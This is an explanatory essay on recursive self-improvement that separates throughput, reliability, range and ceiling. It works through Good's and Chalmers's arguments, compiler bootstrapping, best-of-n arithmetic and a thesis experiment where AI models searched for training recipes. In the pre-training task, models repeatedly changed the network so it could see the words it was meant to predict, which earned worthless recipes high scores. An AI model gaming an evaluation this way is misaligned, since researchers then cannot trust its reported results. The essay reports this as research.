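# Does being better at making things mean making better things? The inference behind recursive self-improvement

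## The question and where it comes from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next. The argument that this process could make machines far more intelligent than people dates from around 1960. It rests on the inference that a machine that is better than people at designing machines will design better machines. This inference is less safe than it looks, because "better at making something" can refer to several different changes.

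Suppose a carpenter spends a year reorganising her workshop. She now makes twenty chairs a month instead of ten and wastes half as much wood on each, but the chairs are the same as before. Another carpenter still makes ten a month and wastes as much wood as ever, but he has worked out how to make a chair that nobody could make before, half the weight of any earlier chair and just as strong. Both carpenters have got better at making chairs.

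"Better at making things" has at least five senses. A producer (a person, team, program or AI system that makes something) gets faster when it makes more of the same product in a given time, and cheaper when each one takes less money or material. Speed and cost together determine its throughput, which is how much it makes per unit of time or money at a given quality. Only throughput changed in the reorganised workshop. A producer gets more reliable when fewer of its attempts fail. If one in five of a carpenter's chairs used to wobble and now one in fifty does, the average chair has improved, but the best one is no better than before. A producer widens its range when it learns to make more kinds of thing, such as when a chairmaker starts making tables. It raises its ceiling, the quality of the best product it can make, when it becomes able to make something better than it could before.

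Only a higher ceiling entails that the best product improves. The other four gains may well lead to a better product, but only if the maker uses them to improve it. A carpenter with free afternoons can try out new joints, but she may just as easily make more of the same chairs. One who has learned to build boats may use what she learned about bending wood to make a better chair. A higher ceiling also doesn't entail the other gains. The inventor of the light chair might need a month to make each one and spoil nine out of ten.

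### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The inference entered the study of AI through the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, Good (1959) held that people could set a "good enough" machine to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In the widely quoted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. In his abstract he added that ultraintelligent machines would design all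 later machines, but he declined to guess what principles they would use.

Quotations of the passage tend to leave out its ending. The blog post *Good 1964*, by flyingpenguin, reproduces the full paragraph, which calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition concerns what happens after the explosion. The step that needs testing is the earlier one, from surpassing us at designing machines to designing even better machines.

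If "surpass" refers to throughput, a machine far surpasses a human team when it produces in an afternoon the designs the team would need a year for, even if those designs are no better. It could do this for decades without producing one machine that the team could not have designed. If "surpass" refers to the ceiling, meaning the quality of the best design, the step nearly follows by definition, since a designer whose best design beats every human design can design a better machine than people can. Good very probably meant this. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made it explicit when he restated the argument, and also stipulated that more speed with no other relevant change does not count as more intelligence. On the ceiling reading, the step depends entirely on whether an actual AI system fits the definition, which figures about speed or cost cannot show. The step also yields only one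 better machine, whereas an explosion requires that machine and each of its successors to be a better designer than the one before.

Writers disagree about how much of this the term "recursive self-improvement" should cover. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper, applies it to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. Under this definition, the system may edit its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may explode, speed up progress by some multiple, or quickly fizzle out. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

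Recursive self-improvement has not begun by Anthropic's definition, but by the wide one it has been happening on a small scale for years. Researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether AI is improving itself. The wide definition is the better one to work with because it leaves the size of the gains to be measured. It also lets the term "round" mean one pass of the process from a system to its successor, however much of the work people did. The word "self" must be read loosely too. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely it refers to, and in current practice the product is usually a new model that people and AI systems have made together.

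The difference between throughput and ceiling turns up in the mathematics too. Several recent models of the process, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, let *A* stand for how efficiently AI uses computation and *C* for the computation available, so that the total AI labour is

*L* = *C* × *A*.

Doubling *A* doubles the labour that a company gets from the same chips, but it doesn't make each AI researcher more able. The paper calls what these models describe an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a labour explosion. It treats the models as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI could also do research on raising its own intelligence, but it adds that there is still no model of the intelligence explosion.

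### How an AI model is made

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. (Good expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".) Developers write a training procedure and supply it with data, and the procedure, not a person, adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

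The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model learns broad general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. One common technique rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems or code that has to pass a test. Last, developers connect the model to other software, making it an agent, which may be able to browse the web, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps.

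A model's quality depends on computation, methods and data. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computation used to train the largest models, or training compute, has grown about fivefold a year, and datasets have grown about two and a half times a year. Better methods have also cut the training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year. An improvement in method that gives the same capability for less training compute is called a compute multiplier; if it halves the compute needed, the multiplier is two. Together, the growth in compute and the better methods give each year's largest training run the effect of ten to thirty times the compute of the year before. Much of that comes from buying and running more chips. A new model can therefore be a good deal better than the last one even if its makers are no more skilled than they were, so the improvement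 alone does not show that they have become better at making models.

Developers find better methods mostly by experiment, and experiments use a lot of computation, separate from training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, with less than 10% going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and other research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of the spending. Three companies are a small sample and the estimates have wide error bars, but all three spent most of the money on working out how to build their models.

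People or AI systems also have to do the research labour, which is the thinking, coding and experimenting. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). AI can contribute to both. In a round of self-improvement, roughly, an AI system writes code, runs experiments and perhaps proposes some. If the experiments turn up a better method, the developers use it in the next large training run. That run produces a new set of weights, and tests on the finished model measure how good it is.

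The carpenter comparison is imperfect because a carpenter works on the chair itself, while the makers of an AI model work on a procedure that forms the model. Their skill affects the model only as far as it shapes the data, the methods or the choice of experiments.

### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, a model is given the code of a real project and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. A benchmark with scores that high is "saturated". It can no longer measure improvement, because two models that solve every task may still differ greatly in the hardest problems they can solve.

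Even below saturation, a higher score can reflect different kinds of "better". Suppose a new model scores 80% where its predecessor scored 60%. It may now reliably solve tasks that its predecessor solved only half the time, which is a gain in reliability. It may have learned kinds of task that other models could already do, which is a gain in range. Or it may solve problems that no earlier model could solve in any number of attempts, and only this would point to a higher ceiling. The overall percentage can't distinguish these cases, though results for individual tasks sometimes can.

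Scores can also mislead because some models may have trained on the test questions, which rewards memory. Most developers do not track or disclose this. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in practice. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

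Salvaggio argues that progress on tasks like coding, where a program can mark answers right or wrong, does not show that models are advancing in the other ways that self-improvement would require. Benchmarks favour such tasks, and post-training now drills models on them. His argument is logically correct, but it gives no reason to think that the other abilities are not improving. To find out, researchers would have to test those abilities.

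### Four checks

AI now writes most of the new code at leading laboratories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much this speeds up one company's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). People who follow the subject closely draw very different conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam accepted that AI already helps to improve itself but estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

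Between the evidence of faster work and the conclusion that machines will go on making better machines lie four checks. Good's explosion has to pass them all, while a more modest claim can do with fewer. In order, they are:

1. Is production faster and cheaper, or is the product better? Counts of code written or hours saved measure throughput. Only a look at the products can show a higher ceiling.
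2. Does the maker's skill reach the product? A producer may become more skilled while something else, such as the supply of chips, limits how good the product can be.
3. Is the better AI also a better builder of AI? A new model can pass harder examinations in law and medicine and be no better at AI research than the model that helped to make it.
4. Do the gains keep up over many rounds? A system may build a better successor, and that successor a better one again, with each improvement smaller than the last until hardly anything is left to gain.

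## The argument written out, and the premise that carries it

Good's inference takes up a single sentence. Chalmers spelled it out as a chain of steps, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that is more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines.
2. So it can design a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that people can design.
3. People designed this first machine, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
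4. The same goes for the machine it designs, and for the one after that. If every machine does what it is able to do, a series of ever more intelligent machines will follow.

Step 3 is the safest, though it looks like the boldest. People designed the first machine, so it can't be more intelligent than the best machine that people can design. If it can design something better than that best machine, it can design something better than itself.

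Step 2 depends on what "better at designing" means. If it means being able to design better machines, step 2 only restates step 1, and step 3 follows. If it means designing faster, more cheaply or more reliably, step 2 doesn't follow, and step 3 is reduced to the claim that the machine can design its equal.

Step 1 is true by definition for Good's machine, but the definition doesn't establish step 4. The second machine is a better designer than the first only if greater intelligence generally brings greater skill at design, among machines as well as between machines and people. Even then, each improvement might be smaller than the last. Chalmers wants the argument to reach superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so he requires each machine to be more intelligent than its maker by at least some fixed margin.

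Chalmers also separates what a system is able to create from what it does create. His conclusion holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as war, lack of interest or a deliberate ban, which could stop capable designers from building anything. He admits that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, could count either as a defeater or as a lack of ability. A designer with excellent ideas but no chips to try them on might be unable to build a better system, or might have the ability but no chance to use it. The argument's logic holds under either reading, but anyone who wants to measure the ability has to choose one.

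### The same argument with numbers

Chalmers wrote a second version of the argument for people who doubt that there is one thing called intelligence, or that anyone could measure it in machines as well as in people. This version works with any capacity that allows a comparison between systems. Here *G* stands for the capacity, and each system has a positive number that measures how much *G* it has. One of his candidates for *G* is programming ability. The argument depends mainly on two definitions.

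The first is *G*′ ("G prime"). For any system *x*, *G*′(*x*) is the highest value of *G* among the systems that *x* can create.

The second is strict tracking. *G* strictly tracks *G*′ if, whenever system *a* has more *G* than system *b*,

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

In other words, a system with 10% more of the capacity can create systems with at least 10% more of it. Chalmers then calls *G* self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more *G* than we have, and if strict tracking holds among all the systems that descend from us in a line of rising *G*.

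Suppose people have a *G* of 100 and a *G*′ of 110. They build the best system they can, AI1, with a *G* of 110. AI1 has 1.1 times as much *G* as its makers, so under strict tracking its *G*′ is at least 1.1 times theirs, or 121. It builds AI2 with a *G* of 121, and AI2 can make a system with 133.1. After *n* rounds *G* is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, so it passes a hundred times the human level by the forty-ninth round.

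The sequence stops if we change one assumption. AI1 still has a *G* of 110, so it programs better than people do, but it is only faster than they are at designing AI systems, no better. Its *G*′ is therefore the same as theirs, 110. It can make thousands of its own equals in an afternoon, but it can't make anything better than itself.

| System | *G*, with strict tracking | *G*′, with strict tracking | *G*, if AI1 only designs faster | *G*′, if AI1 only designs faster |
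|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| AI1 | 110 | 121 | 110 | 110 |
| AI2 | 121 | 133.1 | 110 | 110 |
| AI3 | 133.1 | 146.4 | 110 | 110 |

Progress may not stop at once. Suppose people could reach a *G* of 110 but had so far built only a system with 104. A fast designer with the same ceiling could then raise *G* to 107 and then to 110 before getting stuck. To an observer, those rounds would look just like the beginning of an explosion.

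A harder problem is that the number 110 could mean either the best that people could do with unlimited time or the best they could do by next year. A designer a thousand times as fast would far exceed the second limit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguished a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers likewise treats the two as logically independent. In 2012, though, Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the boundary is hard to draw. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and it would be odd to call such a being faster but not more intelligent.

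*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) objects, using an example from the writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Extra time helps a lot with some problems and not at all with others, so a value for *G*′ means little unless we state the time and resources allowed. With those fixed, a faster designer can produce a better design, but only on problems where the slower designer was short of time.

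An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if nothing else improved with it. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity, *H*, for something people care about, such as the ability to solve scientific problems. Here he asks only for loose tracking, which means that for any level of *H*, however high, some level of *G* guarantees it. *H* may lag far behind *G*. If a hundredfold rise in *H* takes a thousandfold rise in *G*, and *G* grows 10% a round, *H* takes 73 rounds to rise a hundredfold instead of 49. Loose tracking fails if *H* levels off for good, so that past some point even unlimited programming ability would bring no further progress in science.

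### The proportionality thesis

When *G* is intelligence, the whole argument depends on strict tracking. Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in design capacity, the ability to create intelligent systems. He describes it as the argument's most crucial assumption and perhaps the most promising one to attack.

He names three ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, with each gain in intelligence producing a smaller one in the next generation. Or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. The first two would let the process start and then slow it down. The third could prevent it from starting, even if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

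The other condition, that people can create something with more of the capacity than they have, used to attract a good deal of doubt. Walsh objected that enthusiasts assume what they want to show, that human intelligence is enough to start the process. For some capacities that doubt is now out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results by AI systems, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones. People have plainly built systems that can find proofs they had not found themselves. But proving theorems is a different ability from designing AI systems, so the argument depends on the link between the two.

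Walsh attacked that link in what he considered one of the strongest arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He argued that the idea of such growth confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. His evidence was that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and objects without contributing anything to their training method, which people had improved by hard work. That was a fair observation about the systems of 2016. But speech recognisers could not write code or propose experiments, and current models do both, so his evidence is much more dated than his distinction.

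Chalmers's positive case for the thesis takes only a few lines. He expects a 10% gain in abilities related to intelligence to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and these to lead to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. Among people, he writes, a relatively small difference in design capacity seems to make a large difference in what they design. He gives the example of Turing, who designed a computer, and an average human, who designs nothing of importance.

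Chalmers knew that this left the main question open. In 2012 he replied to 26 articles by philosophers, AI researchers and others about his paper, and expressed "mild disappointment" that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought that the success of his arguments, and the prospects of a full-blown explosion, might depend largely on that thesis and on the structure of what he called intelligence space.

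Twelve years later, Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, took up the thesis and criticized the Turing example. The example comes from one moment very early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the same relation will hold through a long series of rounds. It also conflates intelligence with design capacity. Thorstad points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. Chalmers could avoid this problem by speaking of design capacity throughout, but then the machines Turing designed would need some design capacity of their own, and it is not obvious that they had any. It is also unclear why the difference between Turing and an average person should be called small.

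The charge of sliding between two capacities is sound, but it defeats only the example, and the thesis could still be true. The charge of being local is weaker than it first appears, because Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold for ever or for everything. He restricts it in two ways.

One restriction limits the thesis to a class of systems. Chalmers needs only some type of system where people can create the first one and each one can create a better one of the same type. A brilliant historian who couldn't design a thermostat is then no counterexample, because the thesis is no longer about historians. But the defender has to say which class of systems has this property, and Chalmers doesn't name one. The other restriction limits the number of rounds, and he suggests a hundred. At 10% a round, a hundredfold gain takes only 49. But the Turing example covers one round at most, so Thorstad's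 complaint still applies to the other 48.

Chalmers himself raises another difficulty. If the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. For example, the systems with a *G* of 100, 110 and 121 score 2, 2.0414 and 2.0828 when measured by the logarithm of *G*. The first step is now a gain of 2.07% and the second a gain of 2.03%, so strict tracking fails even though the machines are the same. Walsh similarly points out that exponential growth in intelligence is only linear growth on a logarithmic scale.

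Chalmers responds by allowing only measures of intelligence that agree well enough with our intuitions. That rules out perverse scales, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one machine is 10% or 5% more intelligent than another. The claim that each generation improves by the same proportion therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale and justifies the choice.

### One machine against a research community

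The Turing example is also weak because many people did the work it describes as one man's. Good's argument has the same weakness. His machine surpasses "any man however clever", and Chalmers's first threshold is also a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. But designing a modern AI system takes research communities, which build on the tools, data and published results of earlier researchers.

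This leaves a gap in step 2, even if "better" refers to the ceiling. Suppose the cleverest person, working alone, could design a system with a *G* of 60, while the whole research community can reach 110. The community builds a machine with a *G* of 110, and the machine's *G*′ is 90. The machine is a far better designer than any person, but it can't design its equal. The step from "better than any human" to "better than the best that humans can design" requires a machine that can beat all humans working together.

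The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a version of this point in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". *Until Its Time Comes* (undated), a reply to the essay, reports his view that recursive self-improvement happens to human civilisation as a whole but not to individuals. People invent tools that help other people invent better tools, and this doesn't require anyone to be more intelligent than earlier generations.

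Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, similarly argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation such as language, writing and bureaucracy, without any upgrade to individual brains. They describe a Sumerian scribe who kept the accounts for a grain system whose economic function he did not understand. Genewein and colleagues also point to the division of labour, arguing that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every earlier physics text.

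If Chiang is right, a machine as able as the best human researcher would add about as much as one more excellent researcher. It might raise what the community can build from, say, 110 to 112. The next system would then be better, but the community would have produced it, and the machine might have contributed only a modest share.

The obvious reply is that one machine can become many colleagues. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, and run as many copies as their computers allow. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into several versions, divide a problem among them and combine the results. Such a community would also start with knowledge that people have written down, since language models learn from human writing. Chalmers notes that in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine intelligence, had already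 discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) projects from current trends that AI's research capability will grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after it reaches human parity. The paper's simple model suggests that a thousandfold increase in research effort would be enough to fit more than a century of technological progress into a decade. These figures describe the total amount of thinking, and a larger total does not by itself mean a higher limit on how good that thinking can be.

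People disagree about whether many copies of one researcher amount to a research community. In *rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the idea of an intelligence explosion against its recent critics. A discussion of their paper compared a laboratory that makes copies of an imaginary researcher, Ava, with one that hires the same number of additional engineers. The argument for copying is that talent is limited, so the later hires will on average be worse than Ava, while her copies are all as good as she is and can retrain in other specialities. A critic replied that the copies would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people.

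The defender and the critic were partly measuring different things. The defender compared the two laboratories' total research effort, weighted by quality, and on that measure a thousand Avas may well win. The critic asked whether five copies of a chatbot would come up with ideas five times as good, which is a question about how good the best ideas can be. *Superminds Test* (2026) has a definition that fits the critic's question. It says a group has collective intelligence when its result is better than that of its best member working alone. Neither adding members nor improving each one guarantees this. Agents that never read one another's work are equivalent to the same number of separate agents, however able they are.

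There is little evidence yet on how far identical copies can get beyond this. According to Genewein and colleagues, groups in human organisations gain from working in parallel and from the variety that specialisation brings. They find that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel but not from variety, because the specialists tend to be one general model with different instructions. They leave open how much a uniform group can gain from working together.

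So the reply to Chiang succeeds in part. Copying removes the objection that a machine is only one individual, but it does not establish that a society of copies could out-design the human research community. Chiang's own history gives some support to the case for self-improvement. If human societies raised their ceiling over the centuries by building up knowledge and tools, without better brains, then a society of AI systems might do so too, and sooner if its members think faster. In the numerical example, *G*′ stayed at 110 because the stock of knowledge and tools did not change.

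Some writers avoid the gap by setting a higher standard. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom held that the comparison should include the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. A machine that could do this in AI research would satisfy step 2 without relying on Good's definition.

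They also fix the experts' technology at the level of 2010, because people with better tools are harder to beat. A laboratory that builds AI systems today can't fix its researchers' technology at an earlier level, because they already use the latest system in their work. To show that this system could design a better successor on its own, one would have to compare it with the same researchers using it. Genewein and colleagues mention a stricter definition of superintelligence that comes close to such a test, requiring the system to do virtually as well alone as with a large group of people.

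## Is production faster and cheaper, or is the product better?

In AI research, a system's contribution is hard to separate from that of the people using it. Compilers are a simpler case, because a compiler can work on itself and anyone can measure the result by timing it. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the instructions that a processor runs. An optimising compiler also tries to make the machine code run faster without changing what it does. A compiler has source code of its own, so it can translate itself.

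### A compiler that compiles itself

Suppose programmers have written the source code of a new compiler that optimises better than their old one. To run it, they first have to translate it into machine code, and they have only the old compiler to do this with. The result is a working compiler, C1. C1 optimises other programs in the new way because it implements the new source code, but it runs slowly because the old compiler produced its machine code. The programmers then use C1 to translate the same source code again, which produces C2, a compiler that does exactly what C1 does, only faster. Finally, they use C2 to translate the source code into C3.

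The timings below are invented. They show how long each compiler takes to compile a test program and how long that program then takes to run.

| Compiler | Made by | Time to compile the test program | Time the test program takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Old compiler | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| C2 | C1 | 70 seconds | 10 seconds |
| C3 | C2 | 70 seconds | 10 seconds |

C2 needs 30% less time than C1, but C3 is no faster than C2. C1 and C2 are built from the same source code, so they give the same output for the same input. When the input is the compiler's own source code, C1 outputs C2 and C2 outputs C3, so C3 is identical to C2. For the same reason, the test program runs in 10 seconds whichever of the three compiled it.

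By translating itself, the new compiler became much faster, but the programs it produces are the same as before it did so. Someone who timed only the compilers would see the speedup and miss that their products hadn't changed. If the test program ran in 14 seconds when the old compiler translated it, the drop to 10 came from the people who wrote the new source code, before the new compiler had done any work on itself.

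The default way to build GCC, a widely used free compiler, is to compile it three times, according to the *Makefile Targets* page of its documentation. The compiler already on the machine builds the first version, which builds the second, which builds the third. The second and third versions should match, and a command compares them. According to GCC's installation guide, a difference normally means that the second version has compiled the source code incorrectly, which may be a serious bug.

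The guide also describes a build process that records which parts of the compiler run most often and uses the record to optimise them. In a test on an old version, this made GCC about 7% faster at compiling C programs, which is again a gain in throughput.

People on both sides of the debate about self-improvement have used this example. Yudkowsky takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, but in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he compares a self-optimising compiler to a man who buys a single bond. The man earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500, so his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested four fifths of the interest, his holding would compound at 4% a year. Like the man with one bond, the compiler gains only once, because it has no way to turn the time it saves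 into a better compiler.

A compiler that normally ran out of time before trying all its optimisations would do slightly better, since a faster version could try more of them. Suppose the first round adds 30% to its original speed, and each later round adds a tenth as much as the one before (3%, then 0.3%, and so on). The total gain would never exceed a third of the original speed.

Chiang, who doubts that an explosion will happen, also used compilers as an analogy in his 2021 essay. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to the essay, accepts the analogy but disputes what Chiang took it to imply about whether people can understand the resulting program. The reply also discusses his example of an AI program as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster than before for a year. Chiang compared this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred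 years with nothing to do but a programming task.

According to the reply, nobody can attach a second brain to a person, but developers can give an AI model far more computation, and this has been the main way to make models better. The point about computation is right, but it changes the example. Chiang's example is the same program running on faster chips, much as C2 is C1 with faster machine code. In the reply's example, developers use the chips to train a different, larger network, which may well be able to do things the old one could not do in any amount of time.

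Another difference is that C1 can't rewrite the source code it translates, while an AI system that does research can propose changes to the equivalent, the procedure for training its successor. So although the compiler is a counterexample to the general rule that a producer that improves itself will make better products, it leaves open whether AI systems do. Finding out requires looking at what they produce.

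### When more attempts give a better product

Higher throughput can improve the product if the producer makes many attempts, the attempts differ in quality, and someone or something picks the best. How much this helps depends on how many attempts there are and how widely they vary.

Suppose an AI system designs methods for training models. The quality scores of its designs follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of the designs score between 40 and 60. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a single design scores below *x*. The chance that all of *n* independent designs score below *x* is then *F*(*x*)ⁿ, and we can use this to calculate the average score of the best of *n* designs.

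| Designs tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 88.5 |

Going from 10 designs to 100 raises the expected best score by 9.7 points, going to 1,000 adds another 7.3, and going to 10,000 adds another 6.1. Each step takes ten times as many additional designs as the one before and adds less. Even a million designs would raise the expected best score only to about 98.6.

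A more skilled designer needs far fewer tries to reach the same quality. If a second system's designs average 60, with the same spread, its best of 10 is about as good as the first system's best of 100. This advantage grows as both try more designs. The first system would need roughly 50,000 designs to match the second's best of 1,000.

These figures assume that the attempts differ. Running C2 a thousand times on the same source code gives the same output every time. The figures also assume a perfect selector. If the selector can't tell good designs from bad ones, the expected quality is 50 however many designs there are. Most real selectors are somewhere in between. If the correlation between the selector's scores and true quality is 0.5, the top-scoring design out of 1,000 has an expected quality of about 66. A perfect selector could get that from 12 designs.

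The bell curve is also an assumption. If there is a hard limit on how good a design can be, the gains may shrink faster than in the table. If a few rare ideas are far better than all the rest, making many attempts helps more.

AI research often suits this approach because a program can run an experiment and score the result. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that works this way. The system tests an initial set of ideas in experiments, uses all the earlier results to generate new ideas, and repeats this until enough ideas succeed or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A separate AI agent then compares the successful ideas' results and logs on the full benchmark and selects the best idea.

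### An experiment in quantity

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford University doctoral thesis, gives a detailed example of quantity standing in for quality. It defines a continually self-improving AI as a system that, once people have created it, can improve itself better than they can improve it. The thesis covers ways for AI to produce its own training data and an experiment that Yang ran with Chenglei Si and other colleagues to test whether AI can find better training methods.

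The researchers gave three models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, two tasks. In the post-training task, the model had to improve a recipe for teaching a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Every run had the same training time, and the score was the percentage of problems the small model solved in a validation set, which was kept separate from the training data. In the pre-training task, the model had to improve a recipe for training an even smaller language model from scratch. During the search, each run lasted 25 minutes, and the score depended on how well the resulting model predicted text. The researchers then measured how long training with the best recipe took to reach a fixed level of prediction error.

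In each round of the search, a model wrote 50 ideas for the post-training task or 80 for the pre-training task and turned each one into a code change. An automated system ran the changes on specialised chips and returned the scores. After the first round, the model combined ideas that had beaten the starting recipe and proposed new ones unlike any it had tried, relying more on combinations as the search went on. In total, each model produced 500 ideas for post-training and 800 for pre-training.

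| | Starting recipe | Best found by AI | Best found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: problems solved | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach the target | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Most of the ideas were poor. Yang sorted them into adjustments of existing settings and changes to the algorithm. In the post-training task, the average for each model and type of idea was between 44.4% and 48.4%, so a typical idea left the recipe about as good as before or made it worse. The best idea, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored more than 20 points above the average. Sonnet had found that a simpler version of the standard training method worked better for this task, and then tuned the settings precisely. A researcher who could test only one or two of these ideas would probably have gained nothing.

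The human score for post-training came from the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem as an assignment, with the same limit on training time. The AI's lead of 0.6 points is small, and the highest of 500 scores on one set of problems is probably partly due to luck. The time limit applied only to each training run, not to the total number of runs or the resources spent finding the recipe, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the AI or the student would do better with the same total resources.

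In the pre-training task, the AI was less skilled than people, and hundreds of attempts did not make up for the difference. The December 2025 record on a public leaderboard, where programmers compete to train the model as fast as possible, was more than nine times faster than the AI's best recipe.

The experiment also shows how much depends on the selector. In early versions of the pre-training task, models repeatedly changed the network in ways that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict, so worthless recipes got excellent scores. The researchers had to freeze the evaluation settings and write a new test that made the network predict one word-piece at a time. More attempts make this problem worse, because they create more chances for a bad recipe to get a misleadingly high score and be selected. Yang also did not test whether the winning ideas work for larger models or on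 other data, which is mainly what developers of large models would care about.

The gains came from more than the number of ideas tried. In the pre-training task, Yang compared GPT-5's search with the same number of ideas that GPT-5 had proposed independently, without seeing any results. The two started about level, but the search did better from the next round on. The model was learning something from its earlier experiments, so its later attempts improved on its first. However, only Claude 4.5 Opus clearly kept improving as the rounds went on, while the other two models levelled off early.

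Yang and his colleagues also tried to train a model to have better ideas by rewarding it for how well its ideas worked. The average idea improved but the best one did not. Of the five senses of "better", the model improved in reliability but not in ceiling. Someone who looked only at the average would have mistaken this for progress towards better discoveries.

In his conclusion, Yang writes that in all his results "AI compensates for inferior quality with superior quantity." He thinks human researchers are stronger but AI researchers never tire, and that his definition of self-improvement has been met, though only by brute force. This is too generous for the search for training methods, where people still had a much better result on one of the two tasks. The product did improve on the other task, and its user gets the same benefit whether the recipe came from one brilliant idea or from 500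 mostly bad ones. But if the gains came from quantity, the arithmetic of repeated attempts suggests that further gains will take more and more attempts unless the ideas themselves improve.

### Faster minds and better minds

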